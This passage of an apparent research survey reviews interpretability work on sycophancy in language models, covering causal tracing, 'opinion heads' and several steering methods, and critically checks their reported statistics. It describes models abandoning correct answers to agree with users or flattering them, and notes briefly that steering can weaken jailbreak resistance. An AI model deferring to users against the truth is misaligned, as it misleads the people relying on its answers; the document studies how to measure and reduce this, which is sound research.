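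Hase and colleagues also checked whether tracing was more informative for other editing methods and goals. They tested MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, and fine-tuning of one layer or five, with a limit on how far the weights could move. Besides inserting a false answer, they tried to erase the true one, to strengthen it, and to make the model repeat its output from the corrupted run. They also tried fact forcing, which trains the model to give the true answer even when noise obscures the subject, and is close to what a restoration does during tracing. Across all combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most in fact forcing, which has little practical use.

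Hase and colleagues found the same result on GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, with other window sizes, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero. It also held when they scored edits by their effect on rephrased prompts or by their side effects on similar subjects. They did not test larger models or behaviours such as sycophancy, and they warn that other kinds of knowledge may show different trends.

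### Why the place that carries information may not be the place to edit

The residual stream is a running sum, so a developer can change the total at a later layer without changing what earlier layers added. Suppose that layers 5 to 9 each add 1 to the model's score for "Seattle". Tracing would find those layers, because restoring them brings the answer back. But an edit at layer 15 that adds 8 to the score for "Paris" would also change the answer, without altering layers 5 to 9. Hase and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their result: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this would be surprising, since later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones.

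A restored activation also contains what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. A strong effect at layer 15 therefore shows that the information passes through that layer, but the weights that produced it may be in earlier layers. *Weight Patching* (2026) argues more generally that an activation may be important even if the module's own parameters do not implement the behaviour. It proposes swapping weights between models instead of activations.

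The two procedures also differ in what counts as success. A restoration succeeds if it brings back the old answer on a prompt corrupted by noise, whereas an edit has to produce a new answer on ordinary prompts, including rephrased ones, without changing other facts. Hase and colleagues think tracing addresses where the model's representations carry a fact, while an editor needs to know where a change would work best. They do not think this makes tracing useless or its findings wrong. Tracing drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

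Even if tracing identified the right layers, it might not show which intervention would work best. This is hard to test in real models because nobody knows where a fact is stored. *LACUNA* (2026) fixes the storage location before the model sees the data, so researchers have a known answer to test against. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) reports a controlled experiment of this kind on unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a trained model. The method accurately identified where the knowledge had been injected, but this did not predict which intervention would work better.

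A successful edit is also weak evidence that its location has any special role, unless an equally thorough search for edits at random locations gives worse results. Researchers often defend a claimed location by intervening there and showing that behaviour changes. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best possible edit at a given set of locations, and found that the best edits at random locations could work as well as aligning the full model.

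### Locating a mechanism before editing it

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing but think that other kinds of localisation can help. They distinguish methods that measure only a component's effect on the output from methods that first identify the steps of a computation. Earlier research had identified two such steps in factual recall. MLPs look up a subject's attributes and add them to the residual stream, and later components extract the requested attribute and turn it into an answer. Guo and colleagues suspected that causal tracing tends to pick out the components that do the extraction. Editing those components could stop the model from giving the answer in one format while leaving the knowledge in place.

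To find the lookup step for athletes and their sports, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the sport from the activations at each layer. They chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. The CounterFact dataset has too many different answers for this method, so they used path patching, which swaps what one component sends to another and leaves its other connections unchanged. They first found the components that affected the answer directly, then the MLPs that contributed most through those components.

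Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned only the chosen parts of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using the same number of trainable parameters for the lookup, tracing and random locations. Other baselines trained every MLP or the whole model. Editing the lookup MLPs made the old answers harder to recover through multiple-choice questions. These edits also held up better when the team retrained the model on half of the edited facts and tested whether the other half came back. Editing locations chosen by causal tracing or attribution patching often worked no better than training the whole model, and sometimes worked worse.

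The comparison with random MLPs shows that the benefit did not come merely from avoiding attention heads. But the researchers had to identify the lookup step by hand, guided by years of earlier work on factual recall. Sycophancy has no comparably well-studied sequence of steps.

Two other studies also report useful localisation. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) combined causal tracing with tests on the weights, including transplants of weights between models, to find MLP layers that proved important for selectively removing a person's identity from models that handle images and text. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found attention heads whose removal took away a particular capability. This second result is a better precedent for disabling a behaviour than for correcting one, because a developer who wants less sycophancy still needs the model to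 agree with users who are right.

Mueller and colleagues tested how well localisation methods do at their own task, using four small models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B, and tasks in name prediction, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science. Part of their benchmark tests methods for finding circuits, which are sets of components and connections that are enough to reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. They replace everything outside a proposed circuit with values from a counterfactual prompt and check whether the model still prefers the right answer. They repeat this for circuits of many sizes and calculate an average distance from the full model, where 0 is perfect.

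Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75. Attribution patching with integrated gradients on the inputs did best overall (0.00 to 0.22). On the name task, exact activation patching of every connection did very well on GPT-2 Small (0.02) but poorly on Qwen-2.5 (0.49). The poor result seems surprising because the gradient methods only approximate what exact patching measures. Mueller and colleagues point to the smaller number of examples they could run with the exact method, and to a limitation it shares with the approximations. Both score connections one at a time, but the effect of removing many together can differ from the sum of their individual effects.

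Another part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a single variable, such as the position of the right option in a list. Distributed alignment search, which trains directions to match the variable, performed best. SAE features did no better than the ordinary entries of an activation. For the answer token on the easier science questions, for example, the best layer in Gemma-2-2B matched the expected result 99% of the time with ordinary entries and 89% with SAE features.

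*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) summarises a later shared task, to which research teams submitted eight further methods for finding circuits and two for finding variables. One of the teams working on circuits found that a connection could help the right answer on some examples of a task and hurt it on others, so it discarded connections whose effect was not consistently helpful or harmful. Its circuits were among the closest to the full model on the name task, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1-8B they scored 0.45, against 0.09 for plain attribution patching, where lower is better. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on the task. None of these scores measures whether an edit at the chosen place succeeds, and no task includes a user with an opinion.

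### Tracing a user's opinion

Paired prompts suit the study of sycophancy because a researcher can ask the same question with and without the user's opinion. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, using science and medical questions on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In one example, the model correctly chooses (D), helium, until the user says "I believe the answer is (B)", which is hydrogen. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the user's opinion and incorrectly with it.

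Comparing those two runs would confuse the effect of the opinion with the switch from one letter to another. So Chen and colleagues added a third prompt, which contains no opinion and swaps the letters for helium and hydrogen. The model again switches from (D) to (B), this time because (B) is correct. Components that matter for both switches probably handle answers in general, while those that matter only when the user gives an opinion probably carry that opinion.

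They first patched the residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time. In Llama, which has 32 layers, patches from the plain prompt had almost no effect on the exchanged-letters run before layer 17, where the model starts to settle on an answer. In the sycophantic run, the same patches began to restore the right answer at about layer 12. The user's opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model picks an answer, and in principle a developer could intervene on it in those layers without disturbing how the model retrieves answers.

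To locate the effect more precisely, Chen and colleagues patched individual attention heads. The late heads had similar effects in both comparisons (a correlation of 0.85), as expected if they retrieve answers in general. A few earlier heads, which the researchers call opinion heads, mattered mainly when the user had given an opinion. The researchers then tried replacing the output of several opinion heads with their output on the plain prompt and, separately, setting the output of one head to zero.

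| Model | Sycophantic answers left after patching (100% before) | Largest gain in accuracy under pressure from removing one head | Largest loss in ordinary accuracy from removing one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.0% (10 heads), 13.1% (20 heads) | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

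Of the two interventions, only removing heads is practical. Patching needs a copy of the prompt without the opinion, and a developer who had that copy could simply use the model's answer to it. Chen and colleagues used patching to shortlist heads, then removed each one alone, measured accuracy with and without pressure, and ranked the heads by the result. They did not choose by patching score because a head may have several functions, and patching measures only the part of its output that changes with the opinion, while removal eliminates all of it.

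The opinion heads in Llama stayed much the same when the form of the opinion changed. Eight of the top ten reappeared when the model answered freely instead of choosing a letter, when the user objected in a second turn and proposed another answer, and when the user described the wrong answer ("the lightest and most abundant element") instead of naming it. But only four of the top ten reappeared when the user just said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Several of the heads that mattered specifically for this kind of pushback carried the model's original correct answer, apparently suppressing it. A developer should therefore not expect disabling the opinion heads to also stop the model from giving way to "Are you sure?"

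Most of the opinion heads were present before Llama's developers trained it to chat. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in the original model, but their average effect was more than twice as large after chat training (0.116 against 0.051). The ten strongest answer-retrieving heads hardly changed. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that much of a model's sycophancy exists before preference training, though Chen and colleagues compared only the first and final versions.

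Other studies have looked at layers or at different sets of heads. Chen and colleagues credit three earlier studies, including *When Truth Is Overridden*, with finding the point in the late layers where the sycophantic answer overtakes the correct one. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) patched individual heads in three models of up to 8 billion parameters, separately for sycophancy and for lying. The two sets of most important heads overlapped, and the heads' effects on the two behaviours had correlations of 0.49 to 0.93. Chen and colleagues object that the search for these heads contrasted correct opinions with incorrect ones, so the heads may track truth rather than the user's view. If they are right, disabling those heads could weaken the model's ability to recognise a false claim. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) chose its heads with probes instead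 of patching.

The evidence for intervening on the opinion heads is promising but incomplete. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy without an opinion, accuracy under a false opinion and the rate of sycophancy. They did not report what happens when the user's opinion is correct, so a model that always ignores users' opinions could do well on all three measures. They also did not compare removing these heads with removing an equal number of randomly chosen heads, or with steering or prompting. Wang and Veitch got good results at random locations, so without the random-head comparison it is unclear whether the opinion heads are an unusually good place to intervene.

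### How a trace can mislead

The choice of corruption affects the result. Meng and colleagues found similar patterns when they extended the noise to words after the subject, but much weaker noise left the clean and corrupted runs too similar to reveal any indirect effect. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, attribution patching on GPT-2 Small's name task scored 0.03 when they replaced activations with values from a counterfactual prompt, and 0.29 when they replaced them with averages.

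The choice of metric can matter as much. Suppose a model has only two possible answers, and a patch improves the right one by 4 logits. If the right answer had trailed by 6 logits, its probability rises from 0.2% to 12%. If it had trailed by 2, its probability rises from 12% to 88%. The patch's effect is the same in both cases when measured in logits, but much larger in the second when measured in probability.

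Controls can catch some false positives. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) requires each patch to outperform two controls, one that copies from a prompt with the same rule but different words, and one that patches the same number of random heads outside the circuit. For sycophancy, a similar control could copy activations from an unrelated question with its own stated opinion. Chen and colleagues ran a version of this to find out what information the opinion heads carry. Swapping an opinion head between questions raised the other question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as swapping an answer-retrieving head. They concluded that an opinion head mostly holds a pointer to the user's choice, which is meaningful only within its own prompt.

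Backup components cause the opposite error. Suppose two attention heads both carry the user's opinion, and the model defers to that opinion if either head is active. Removing one head changes nothing, so a search that tests heads one at a time would dismiss both, although removing both would end the sycophancy. A later component may also take over when an earlier one stops working. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) argues in its title that factual recall has this kind of redundancy. Testing groups of heads helps, but the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of heads.

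Patching only one direction within an activation can create an effect that plays no part in the model's unpatched behaviour. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 when the user gives an opinion and −1 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. The second controls the answer, but it is 0 on both prompts. Replacing the whole activation (1, 0) with (−1, 0) doesn't change the answer. Patching only along the diagonal direction (1, 1), which mixes the two numbers, turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). This changes the answer because the second number now has a value it had on neither prompt. Any method that searches for the direction with the largest effect can select such a mixture. Patching the whole activation is a useful check, because in this example it has no effect.

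Training can also make accurate tracing results out of date. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) examines this problem in methods that locate components before updating them, and finds that gradient-based methods were better at predicting some of the components that would matter after the update. A developer who fine-tunes a model after tracing it would have to trace it again.

Some behaviours may not be confined to a few components. Even for a plainly stated opinion, the signal was spread over more attention heads in Mistral and Gemma than in Llama. Inflated praise and approval of a user's conduct are harder to trace, because patching normally compares the scores of two possible tokens, while these forms of sycophancy run through a whole reply. A researcher could ask for a one-word verdict, as *ELEPHANT* does with two-sided quarrels, but the trace would then show where the model forms that verdict.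 The flattering tone of a longer answer might depend on other components.

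## Steering experiments on sycophancy

Steering can sharply cut a model's sycophancy score without retraining, but the standard vector also makes the model less willing to agree with users who are right. Several newer methods reportedly avoid this side effect. The most encouraging evidence is for steering individual attention heads, but it covers only two small models and is convincing for only one.

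### How contrastive activation addition works

Most steering experiments on sycophancy use contrastive activation addition (CAA) or compare a new method with it. CAA, which Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2024), computes a mean-difference vector from pairs of answers to the same question. Yang and colleagues used a recent version to study how sycophancy arises during training, and their procedure illustrates each step.

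They started with 450 questions from the standard opinion test, each with the user's biography, a stated view and two answers, A and B. The model reads each question twice, once followed by the letter that agrees with the user and once by the other letter. The researchers record the residual stream at that letter, which is the only token that differs, and average the differences:

v = average of [a(question + sycophantic letter) − a(question + other letter)]

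The topic and the user's biography are the same in both versions, so the subtraction removes them.

The next step is to choose a layer and a strength, α. Yang and colleagues scaled each layer's vector to length 1, then multiplied it by α and by the standard deviation of the activations along it, so that the same α has a comparable effect at every layer. They tried α = ±1, ±2 and ±3 on 300 further questions. Steering changed the answers most without degrading them at layer 15 in SmolLM3, layer 13 in OLMo 3 and layer 12 in Tülu 3.

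A developer also has to choose the tokens at which to add the vector. Rimsky and colleagues added it at every token after the user's prompt. Yang and colleagues added it at every token, including those in the user's message, which may change how the model processes the question as well as how it answers.

Rimsky and colleagues tested CAA on Llama 2 Chat, on sycophancy and several other behaviours. It changed both multiple-choice answers and free text, added to the effects of fine-tuning and system prompts, and only slightly reduced general capability. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) examined effects on individual inputs as well as averages. The same vector had a strong effect on some inputs, little effect on others, and the opposite of the intended effect on some. For some concepts, irrelevant features of the question,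 such as which letter marked the target answer, accounted for much of this variation. The vectors often still worked when the researchers changed the prompt, but for several concepts they did not.

Newer models show similar variation. Yang and colleagues wrote 20 open-ended prompts (with the help of Claude Opus 5) in which the user holds a plausible but mistaken belief, and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the sycophancy of each reply from 0 to 100. Steering away from sycophancy with α = −3 made eight of SmolLM3's replies less sycophantic and three more so, and left the rest unchanged. The average score fell from 23.0 to 16.8 in SmolLM3, from 21.5 to 16.2 in Tülu 3 and from 27.2 to 16.2 in OLMo 3, and the replies stayed coherent. Only OLMo 3's fall was large compared with its standard error (11.0 points against 3.2). Steering towards sycophancy had a much larger effect on SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, raising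 their scores to 49.5 and 41.8, so a vector can be much better at producing sycophancy than at removing it.

The effect of CAA may not grow steadily with steering strength. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, tested it on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When a mathematics question included a wrong suggestion from the user, unsteered Gemma-2-9B followed it 57.1% of the time. The strongest steering in either direction reduced this to 18.6%, and the rate of honest answers was also the same in both directions. A vector that captured only sycophancy should have made the model follow wrong suggestions more often in one direction and less often in the other.

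### Testing both sides of each topic

A vector made by contrasting agreement with disagreement may simply make a model disagree more. To test this, Buchan wrote two opposing statements on each of 25 topics. Some topics are matters of taste, such as whether cats are better than dogs. On others, such as remote work, training may have given the model a preference. The rest are common misconceptions and plain facts. In each trial, Buchan presented one statement as the user's view and asked the model to reply as a friend in a casual conversation, answering YES or NO with an explanation. The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, quantised to 4 bits (its weights stored at low precision to save memory), and Buchan collected 20 replies to each statement.

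Buchan calls this design dual-stance testing. Without steering, the model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies but usually disagreed with the reverse statement, so it seems to have a stable preference for books. An ordinary test would count that agreement as sycophancy. On seven topics the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time, and Buchan classified only these as sycophantic.

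He then computed the average difference between activations before disagreement and before agreement at layer 8, and added it with α = 2. Agreement changed as follows:

| Topic | First statement | Opposing statement |
|---|---|---|
| Matters of taste | −92% | −75% |
| Opinions the model may have learned | −65% | −25% |
| Common misconceptions | −24% | −20% |
| Plain facts | little change (false, below 6% before steering) | −20% (true) |

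The model confirmed true statements less often, for example that people have landed on the moon or that vaccines don't cause autism. A test containing only the false statements would not have shown this, because the model already rejected them.

The vector reduced agreement much more on the sycophantic topics than on correct facts. Agreement on the sycophantic topics started at 93.2% and fell by 88.9%, while agreement on correct facts started at an average of 95.7% and fell by only 14.3%. (For at least one of the six correct facts, the model agreed only 55% of the time, so 95.7% can't be the average for all six. The 14.3% presumably applies to facts with high starting rates, and the 20% in the table to the whole group.) Since both groups started at similar rates, a higher starting rate doesn't explain the larger drop on the sycophantic topics. A random vector produced a gap of only 7.3 points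 between the two groups' drops, compared with 74.6 for the real one.

A sweep of α shows the trade-off more clearly. At α = 1, the model agreed with 33% of the sycophantic statements and 78% of the correct facts. At α = 2, the figures were 9% and 72%. At least 88% of replies were valid throughout this range, but at α = 4 fewer than 68% were, which Buchan considers the start of output collapse. A developer who chose α = 2 would remove most of the sycophancy, but the model would fail to confirm more than a quarter of these well-known facts.

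The prompt mattered as much as the vector. Without the instruction to act as a friend, agreement on the sycophantic topics was only 5%, and it was 2% when the prompt asked for an expert's honest assessment. Under the neutral prompt there was almost no sycophancy to remove, yet steering at α = 1 lowered agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70%. Under the friendly prompt, the same steering lowered it by only 3%. This is hard to reconcile with the sweep, which found 78% agreement at the same strength with the same kind of prompt, so the comparison between prompts is uncertain. The fall from 100% to 70% is still a reason not to leave a vector on in every conversation.

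### Why the vector could not use a difference in the activations

Buchan also checked whether the model represents sycophantic and factual agreement differently. For each kind, he found the subspace spanned by the main directions in which the layer 8 activations varied. He then measured the overlap between the two subspaces on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). The overlap was 0.15 to 0.20, compared with about 0.32 for random splits of the same activations, so the model seems to distinguish the two kinds of agreement.

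The steering vector nevertheless had almost equal components in both subspaces (a ratio of 0.90 to 0.97). To see how this can happen, suppose an activation consists of three numbers, which represent general readiness to agree, deference to the user, and recognition that a claim is true. Sycophantic agreement is (1, 1, 0), factual agreement is (1, 0, 1) and disagreement is (0, 0, 0). If the examples contain equal amounts of both kinds of agreement, their average is (1, ½, ½), and the vector towards disagreement is (−1, −½, −½). This vector opposes both kinds equally, even though the second and third numbers make them easy to tell apart.

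In the example, a developer could do better by contrasting sycophantic agreement with factual agreement, which gives (0, 1, −1), and subtracting the result. Buchan tested only the pooled contrast. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that sycophantic agreement and praise have separate directions that researchers can steer independently, which suggests that choosing examples more carefully may help. But even if researchers can read a difference from the activations, they may still be unable to use it to control the model.

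The equal components do not explain why agreement fell so much further on the sycophantic topics. Buchan offers two explanations. The difference may develop as the model generates its reply, with early changes in wording building up more when the model is merely complying than when it knows a fact. Or a few attention heads may hold separate signals, which become diluted when the residual stream adds up the output of every component. Steering those heads should be more selective if dilution is the cause, but steering heads at one layer should not help if the difference develops during generation.

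These findings come from one small, quantised model with one type of vector. The 20 replies to each statement are repeated samples from the same prompt, so they provide little evidence of how the results would vary with different wording. When Buchan tried the same method on Mistral-7B-Instruct, agreement on sycophantic topics fell only from 96% to 85%, too small a drop to test specificity meaningfully.

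### Steering individual attention heads

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues steered attention heads in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They asked the models questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and followed each answer with mild doubt, such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They trained a probe on each head to predict whether the model would abandon a correct answer, then took the heads with the most accurate probes and pushed each one's output away from its probe's learned direction. For comparison, they also used probes to steer the MLPs and the residual stream.

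| Correct first answers abandoned | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

The probes were highly accurate in places where steering had little effect. In Gemma, they reached 99.6% accuracy on the residual stream at layer 15, yet steering the residual stream did not reduce the sycophancy rate. In Llama, steering the attention heads in a random direction lowered the rate by 9 points, about a third of the 26.7-point fall with the real directions. Part of the improvement may therefore come from disturbing the heads, whatever the direction.

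Nearly all the published percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If the test set was that size, Gemma abandoned 35 of 86 correct answers before steering and 31 of 90 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Llama abandoned 44 of 85 before steering and 21 of 84 afterwards, which is much stronger evidence of an effect.

The same counts give a rough check on specificity, since a model should still reconsider when a user questions a wrong answer. Combining the published accuracy before and after the user's objection with the rates in the table suggests that Gemma corrected 19 of 78 wrong answers without steering and 29 of 74 with it, while Llama corrected 20 of 79 without steering and 18 of 80 with it. So steering these heads did not make either model generally unwilling to change an answer, unlike the fine-tuning that Ma and colleagues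 tested. Accuracy on the first answer also changed little (52.4% to 54.8% in Gemma and 51.8% to 51.2% in Llama). However, the user in this test only expresses doubt, so the test does not show whether a steered model would still agree with someone who states the right answer.

The benefit was smaller on other question sets. With the same settings, Gemma's rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC, a set of science questions. Llama's rate fell by 5.1 points on MMLU and 6.7 points on ARC. Some steered replies also kept their sycophantic tone. On a question about how close in time dinosaurs and other species lived, one model first told the user they were "absolutely correct" to question it and apologised, but then repeated its original, correct answer.

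Genadi and colleagues also compared the sycophancy directions with the "truthful" directions that earlier researchers found in attention heads. Steering Gemma along the truthful directions made both its first and second answers more accurate, but the share of correct answers it abandoned hardly changed. Knowing the answer and sticking to it under pressure appear to be partly separate, so higher accuracy is not evidence of less sycophancy.

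### Vectors for roles and character traits

A developer may not need examples of sycophancy to make a useful vector. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used role vectors from a public library. Each vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it plays a role and when it answers as its normal self. They steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B towards three critical roles and compared the results with those from a CAA vector made from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. They tested the models on 300 philosophy questions with a user's opinion attached.

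For each model, the table shows a logit change and a rate. The logit change is how much the model's average preference for the user's answer shifted, and the rate is how often it chose that answer. Without steering, the rate was 59.7% for Gemma and 84% for Qwen.

| Vector | Gemma, logit change | Gemma, rate (points) | Qwen, logit change | Qwen, rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
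| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random (average of ten) | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

Kelkar and colleagues emphasise the logit results, in which the three roles averaged 68% of CAA's effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. Measured by rate, the figures are 103% on Gemma and 62% on Qwen. The two measures can disagree because the rate changes only when the model chooses a different answer. The Judge vector considerably weakened Qwen's preference for the user's answer, but often not enough to change its choice.

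Random vectors also lowered Qwen's average logit by 1.10 at the strength used for CAA, more than half of CAA's 1.97 reduction. Some of the apparent success of CAA and the role vectors on Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the model, whatever the direction.

To look for side effects, the researchers gave Qwen eight true and eight false claims. The unsteered model and the Skeptic, Judge and CAA versions gave the right fact every time. The Devil's Advocate version did so 13 times, and its other three replies were unclear. An earlier keyword count had given Judge 14, Skeptic 13 and CAA 9, but it had marked correct replies as wrong, including one in which the CAA version agreed that 2 + 2 = 4. An AI model did the new grading and wasn't blind to which vector had produced each reply, and many of the saved replies were cut off. With only 16 easy claims, the test could have missed a loss as large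 as the one Buchan found. Kelkar and colleagues did not test general capability.

A role's name is also a poor predictor of how its vector will affect sycophancy. Steering towards agreeable roles, such as Peacekeeper, did not reliably increase sycophancy. Scientist and Contrarian, which are more critical roles, reduced it on Gemma when the model was steered towards them, but on Qwen when it was steered away from them. So a developer still needs sycophancy examples to choose the sign and strength of the steering, even if the vector already exists.

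In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) made vectors for traits, including sycophancy, from written descriptions. A language model turned each description into questions and instructions to show either the trait or its opposite. The model under study answered the questions under both kinds of instruction, and the researchers discarded answers that did not follow them. The trait vector is the difference between the model's average activations for the two remaining sets of answers. Subtracting this vector from the activations while the model runs weakens the trait, but strong steering can also lower scores on tests of general knowledge.

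They found that steering during fine-tuning could avoid much of this damage. The developer adds a vector that makes the model *more* sycophantic during training, then removes it at the end. If some training examples reward sycophancy, ordinary training would change the weights to produce it. When the vector already produces it, training changes the weights less in that direction, so removing the vector removes most of the sycophancy. This limited the unwanted change in character and preserved general ability better than steering the finished model. However, the method only helps developers who are about to fine-tune a model, and Kelkar and colleagues did not include trait vectors in their comparison.

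### Scaling activations instead of adding to them

The method that Chen, Feng and colleagues propose, PCA-guided Activation Scaling, stretches or shrinks what is already in the activation. They collected 200 pairs of prompts, computed the difference in activations for each pair, and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which those differences vary most. They kept the top 100 or 150 directions, depending on the model, and split each activation into the part that lies in those directions and the rest:

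h′ = μ + β² × (part of h − μ in the chosen directions) + β × (rest of h − μ)

Here μ is the average difference, and β = 1 leaves the activation unchanged. In the researchers' experiments, values above 1 made the model more honest and values below 1 made it more sycophantic, which the formula alone doesn't determine.

On three models and three question sets, the method moved behaviour by an average of 15.4 percentage points in each direction, compared with 8.7 for four alternatives. That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because two of the alternatives were weak. The method's largest reduction in sycophancy averaged 15.4 points, compared with 13.2 for CAA and 13.4 for showing the model a few examples in the prompt. Its clearer advantage is predictability. The rank correlation between β and honesty averaged 0.92, where 1 means that honesty rises with every increase in β, compared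 with −0.12 for CAA.

This predictability depends on careful tuning. Changing the layer lowered the correlation to 0.18, and changing the number of directions lowered it to 0.09. Different exponents gave at most 0.48. Tests on free text suggest that the effect carries over, but each used only 30 examples. In one, Qwen's honest replies to *ELEPHANT* quarrels rose from 57.9% to 87.0%. All the main scores measure how often the model resists a wrong suggestion. Showing that the method is more specific than CAA would also require it to pass a test in which the user is right.

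### Letter habits and built-in correlations

A steering vector can pick up a habit of choosing one letter. Suppose each pair's difference contains a sycophancy component s, plus a letter component l when the sycophantic answer is A, or −l when it is B. If the sycophantic answer is A in a share p of the pairs, the average is

v = s + (2p − 1)l

With p = 0.8, the vector contains 0.6l, so adding it also makes the model choose A more often. Yang and colleagues removed the letter component by making A the sycophantic answer in exactly half of their questions. They also checked the vector by making a second one from different questions in the same format. The two vectors pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity 0.89 to 0.96, where 1 means the same direction).

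The same problem can arise from the wording of the options, which in some of these questions are "Agree" and "Disagree" with a statement. If most of the users in the examples agree with the statement, a vector for taking the user's side will also push the model towards answering "Agree". Swapping the letters does not fix this, because "Agree" remains the sycophantic answer whether it is labelled A or B. The examples also need equal numbers of users who agree and disagree, so that the sycophantic answer is "Disagree" half the time.

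The test questions need balancing too. Kelkar and colleagues found that Gemma chose option A 93% of the time, so they showed every question with the answers in both orders. A model that always chooses A then picks the user's answer exactly half the time, which looks neutral. Gemma's rate of picking the user's answer fell from 59.7% to about 50%, but a stronger habit of choosing A could have had the same effect. The average logit also fell, and it is more informative here because a constant preference for A cancels out across the two orders.

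*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tests steering on prompts in which a fictitious expert endorses a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The researchers estimated which five tokens in the prompt contributed most to the model's answer, blanked them out, and used the resulting change in activations as a steering vector. Steering lowered the rate of agreement with the expert in all 30 combinations of five models and six prompt layouts. The largest fall was from 96.1% to 25.1%.

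They found a correlation of 0.75 between the rate before steering and the improvement, and concluded that steering gives the largest gains where the problem is most severe. But the improvement is the rate before steering minus the rate after it, so the starting rate appears in both quantities. If the rates before and after had nothing to do with each other, the expected correlation would still be

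s_before / √(s_before² + s_after²)

where the two terms are the standard deviations of the rates before and after. In the published results these are about 17.3 and 12.5 points, which gives 0.81. The observed correlation is slightly below what unrelated numbers would produce, so it is no evidence that steering adapts to the severity of the problem.

Buchan's results need similar caution. He measured the model's sycophancy on each topic by the lower of its two agreement rates, and found a correlation of 0.88 with the effect of steering. This may be partly because the model has less agreement to lose on a topic where it already rejects one side. But he also predicted the effects on 12 new topics, with a correlation of 0.84 between predicted and actual effects, and the comparison between groups with similar starting rates does not depend on the correlation.

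The lowest sycophancy rates in the study by Nguyen and colleagues could mean either that steering made the models resist pressure or that it left them unable to answer the questions. In the best result for each of four models, steering left the rate between 24.3% and 25.3%, which the researchers interpret as a shared state in which deference is largely suppressed. But the questions have four options, and the expert endorses each wrong option in turn, so a model that guessed at random would agree with the expert 25% of the time. A model that always chose the same letter would come close to that rate, and one that always answered correctly would score zero. The accuracy of the steered answers would show which explanation is right.

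### What happens to the text at high strength

Free-text answers make it easier to see when a model has broken down. When steered strongly towards the Pacifist role, Qwen repeated "the truth that is the truth" and gave no usable answer to any of the 16 factual claims. A random vector at ten times the strength used for the critical roles also made it repeat itself, so the strength of the steering probably caused the repetition as much as the vector's meaning did.

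Steering several layers at once can have similar effects. Genadi and colleagues found that steering several MLP layers sometimes produced loops such as "Einstein, but Einstein…" It also made the model's statements less accurate. Before any pressure from the user, Llama-3.2-3B answered 51.8% of questions correctly, both without steering and with one MLP layer steered. Steering four layers at the same strength reduced accuracy to 41.5%.

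Multiple-choice scores can hide this damage. At one of CAA's strongest settings, the rate at which Gemma-2-9B chose its honest answer to one set of questions fell from 75.0% to 0.9%, while its sycophancy rate rose from 25.0% to 45.0%. More than half of its replies were neither honest nor sycophantic. If a test reported only how often the model chose the user's answer, these replies would count as resistance to pressure.

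Steering for a harmless trait can weaken a model's safeguards, including its resistance to jailbreaks, even when the text stays fluent.

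## Experiments with sparse autoencoder features

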